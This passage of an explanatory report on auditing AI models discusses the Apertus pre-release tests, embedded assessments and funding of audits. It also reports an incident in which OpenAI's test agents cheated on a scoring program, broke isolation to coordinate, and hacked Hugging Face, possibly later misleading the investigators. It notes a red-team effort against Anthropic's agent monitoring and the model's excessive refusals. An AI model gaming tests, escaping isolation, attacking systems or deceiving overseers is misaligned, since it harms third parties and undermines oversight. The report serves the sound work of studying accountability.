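Xu and colleagues publish their chatbot's system prompt in an appendix, but other companies that host Apertus can use a different prompt without telling anyone.

### The Apertus pre-release tests

A month before the release of Apertus 1.5, about 50 engineers and other experts from 15 organizations tested whether the models were ready for use in services. They found problems that the Apertus team's own tests had missed.

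The company OnPrem.ai investigated why the 70B model was inventing tool results. A model that needs a tool should write a request and stop, so that other software can run the tool and return the result. A faulty generation configuration let the model continue past the request and write the result itself. In a service with web search, users could have read "search results" that no search engine had returned. OnPrem.ai confirmed that correcting the configuration fixed the problem, so an auditor would not have found the cause in the training data.

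Another company, Infomaniak, wrote software for processing images and audio on GPUs. The Apertus team reviewed it and found that when the software processed several files together, padding them with zeros to the same size, it changed the tokens the model received. The software now processes each file separately.

OnPrem.ai also tested compressed versions. Storing the weights in 8 bits made almost no difference, but using a 4-bit format in the attention layers of the 8B model produced invalid numbers instead of probabilities. Mixing the two formats lets the 70B model run on a single GPU with 96 GB of memory. Users with limited hardware may well choose that version over the one the team benchmarked.

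In September 2026, the team measured the speed of the 70B model at five hosting companies and on its own servers. Replies of the same length took between 1.9 and 4.3 seconds. The team could not compare the quality of the answers, because most of its benchmarks need the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. Several of the companies don't provide those probabilities, and neither does the team's own service. Request limits slowed the other tests.

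An auditor can still make a rougher comparison by sending the same questions to a company's hosted model and to a local copy of the public weights. Large differences would suggest that the company had changed something, but would not identify the change.

### Altered copies and new uses

An audit of the released weights also reveals little about versions that other people have fine-tuned, since even narrow training can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that a finding should apply only to the version, settings and use that the evaluator examined. Someone should review the finding again after an update or any other change to the system.

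Whether a model needs an independent evaluation can depend on how it is used. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts emails in one company and screens job applicants in another. Only the second use may need an independent evaluation.

Public weights make it easier to tell whether an old audit still applies. If a copy's files have the same hashes as the official ones, the findings about the weights carry over, though findings about a service may not. If the hashes differ, the auditor can rerun the most important tests on the copy.

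### What happens inside the developer

A released pipeline contains almost no evidence about:

- how well the developer protects its computers and users' data
- how its staff use AI models in their own work, including unreleased ones
- how it notices and responds to incidents
- who decided to release a model, and what objections they overruled.

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine whole companies. A model can cause harm even if it is never released to the public, and testing each model separately can miss risks that come from how a company uses it.

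While the team behind Apertus, an open language model, was downloading images from the web, its program repeatedly tried to reach addresses on security blacklists. Internet providers eventually blacklisted an address that the supercomputing centre shared among many research projects. The team paused the downloads and built a better filter, which rejected fewer than 0.01% of downloads in its first full run. The filter is public, but outsiders know why the team needed it only because Xu and colleagues described the incident.

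### The most capable models are closed

The developers of the most capable models do not release their pipelines. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still perform worse than open-weight ones, though the gap varies by task. On RULER, a long-document test, the fully open Apertus 1.5 70B scores 65.9% with inputs of about 128,000 tokens, while the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B scores 94.9%. But on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, the 8B Apertus model beats every other model in the comparison, including open-weight ones.

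Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). On 1 September 2026, the top four models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open-weight.

Outsiders usually have little access to closed models. When Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had no more access than the public. A few got early or deeper access, usually under confidential contracts, and depended on the company's goodwill to keep it. Companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators examine the new version.

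In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add that evaluators often get too little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI found out only a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so publishing the pipelines of its public models would not have covered the prototype.

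OpenAI invited three researchers to investigate. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it.

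The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. They had agreed with the company to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to hide their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

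OpenAI requested the last question. The agreement excluded questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended and how the company planned to prevent another one. It also excluded the question of how the behaviour arose during training, which auditors of an open model could investigate with its checkpoints and data.

Within those limits, the outside researchers saw much more than outsiders normally do. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought. OpenAI first provided only about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the outside researchers pointed out that these were incomplete, it provided a much broader set. To test the new set, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the record of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the set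 included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

The researchers could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught several mistakes in the analysis and could not rule out that the model had misled them.

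METR took no payment, but the researchers used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it, but readers cannot check this.

The researchers also worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They write that this concern affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Auditors of a public release face less of this pressure because they need no invitation.

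### Ways to examine closed models more deeply

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first one. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

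Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that such assessments run continuously and produce a detailed public report at least every three months. Companies could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings. The evaluators would say whether any removal affected their conclusions. OpenAI had much broader rights over the METR report.

Kalkar and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that developers still largely decide who evaluates them and on what terms. They note that disputes over publication have already begun. Goyal and colleagues describe a range of options, from a few embedded evaluators with deep access to many outside auditors with more independence and less access.

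A company could also let auditors search its training data without giving them a copy, using a tool like the public one for the Pile. For sensitive information in general, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors see it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarize it for them. For training data, a search tool would be simpler, and METR's experience is a reason for caution about AI summaries.

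Auditors would still need a way to check that the tool covered all the data. The company might also see the auditors' searches, which could reveal secret test questions.

| Arrangement | What auditors can examine | How the developer can limit the audit | Who can repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full public release | Weights, checkpoints, data and code | By leaving something out of the release | Anyone with enough skill and computing power |
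| Secure search of training data | Search results and extracts | By controlling the tool and who may use it | Other auditors the developer admits |
| Embedded assessment | Internal systems, staff and documents | By setting the scope and removing information from the report | Other evaluators the developer admits |

After any of these audits, auditors can disclose their findings in stages. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. This lets auditors record evidence they can't publish, but it doesn't make them more independent, and the public still can't check the evidence.

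An open developer could also host embedded evaluators. They could examine its security and release decisions while other auditors worked on the public files.

### The case against full release

The most serious objection is misuse. Anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals, and a developer can't recall downloaded copies. Xu and colleagues accept this, and write that the main protection against malicious use of Apertus is the models' limited ability, not their safety training.

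Apertus 1.5 70B scores 56.7% on WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Llama 3.3 70B, which people could already download, scores 57.1%. This is some evidence that releasing Apertus gave attackers little that they didn't already have. But a multiple-choice test is only a rough guide to practical help, and the same argument would not justify releasing a model much more capable than those already available.

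Most of this risk comes from the weights, so the objection applies almost as much to open-weight models. Evaluation code and training logs add little, and early checkpoints may add a bit more because an attacker may not have to remove refusals from them. A developer could publish the data and code of a dangerous model without its weights, but then outsiders could not test the model or confirm that the data had produced it.

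Companies also fear that rivals will copy their work. Withholding the pipeline protects them only partly because, as Goyal and colleagues point out, people with ordinary interface access can extract training data or train an imitation. Mozilla's estimate suggests that open-weight developers catch up in only about four months, even though the leading companies keep their methods secret. Publishing those companies' pipelines might shrink the gap further, though nobody has measured by how much.

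This is a strong reason for a company that depends on sales not to publish everything, but a weak reason to refuse access to auditors bound by confidentiality. Public projects often want others to copy them. The Apertus team, for example, encourages other institutions to continue training its models or use them to train new ones.

Publishing training data can also create legal trouble, because copyright owners can search it for their work. The Pile, for example, drew copyright complaints, though these don't show how often open developers face lawsuits. Keeping the data secret makes a violation harder to find but doesn't make the use of the data lawful.

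Developers can reduce the legal risk of releasing data by choosing data with clear licences and linking to other organizations' copies, as the Apertus team do, but Xu and colleagues do not claim that their measures are legally sufficient. Companies may also worry that embedded evaluators will discover legal problems during private audits. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on what happens if a court or regulator demands the evaluators' material.

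### Who audits open models, and who pays

Nobody seems to have published a count of audits of fully open models. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists outside research that used the institute's Olmo models, including studies of demographic bias in medical uses and of how models reason about drug names. These studies are useful, but using an open model to learn about AI is different from checking the developer's claims about it.

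A study listed by Ai2 is closer to an audit because it checks whether models' stated knowledge cutoffs match the information they rely on. So is Spiesberger and colleagues' search for test questions in Olmo 3's data, because it examined how well Ai2 had removed them. Researchers also tested a developer's claim when they discovered that a Pythia model had been trained on the wrong dataset, but they did so while developing a general method. Under a strict definition, there are probably few audits.

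Academic researchers have more reason to look for surprising results than to carry out routine checks. A finding that a developer's documentation is accurate could be valuable to a hospital, but it would be hard to publish. Companies that want to use or host a model have a more practical incentive to check it, as the Apertus pre-release tests show, but they will concentrate on whether it works in their own products.

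An auditor of an open model doesn't have to pay for access, but still needs staff and computing power. If the developer pays for these, the auditor may be reluctant to criticize it. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate the people who pay from the people who evaluate, and discuss a fund that would pay qualified evaluators.

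An older model comes from Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* describes how it grew into the TÜV inspection system, which now covers products from cars to medical devices. An inspector that also insures the product loses money if it misses a fault, so it has good reason to be careful.

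New laws in Illinois and California may lead to more paid audits, but they seem unlikely to lead to one of Apertus or Olmo. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to hire independent auditors every year. California has created an official status for organizations that evaluate AI, but does not require developers to use them.

Public funders could give outside auditors computing time at little extra cost. The Apertus 1.5 project received about 9 million GPU-hours. One per cent of that would be 90,000 GPU-hours, enough to repeat the 8B model's preference training about 78 times. Most of the model's excessive refusals arose during that stage. The supercomputing centre that provides the time also helps develop Apertus, so someone else would have to choose the auditors.
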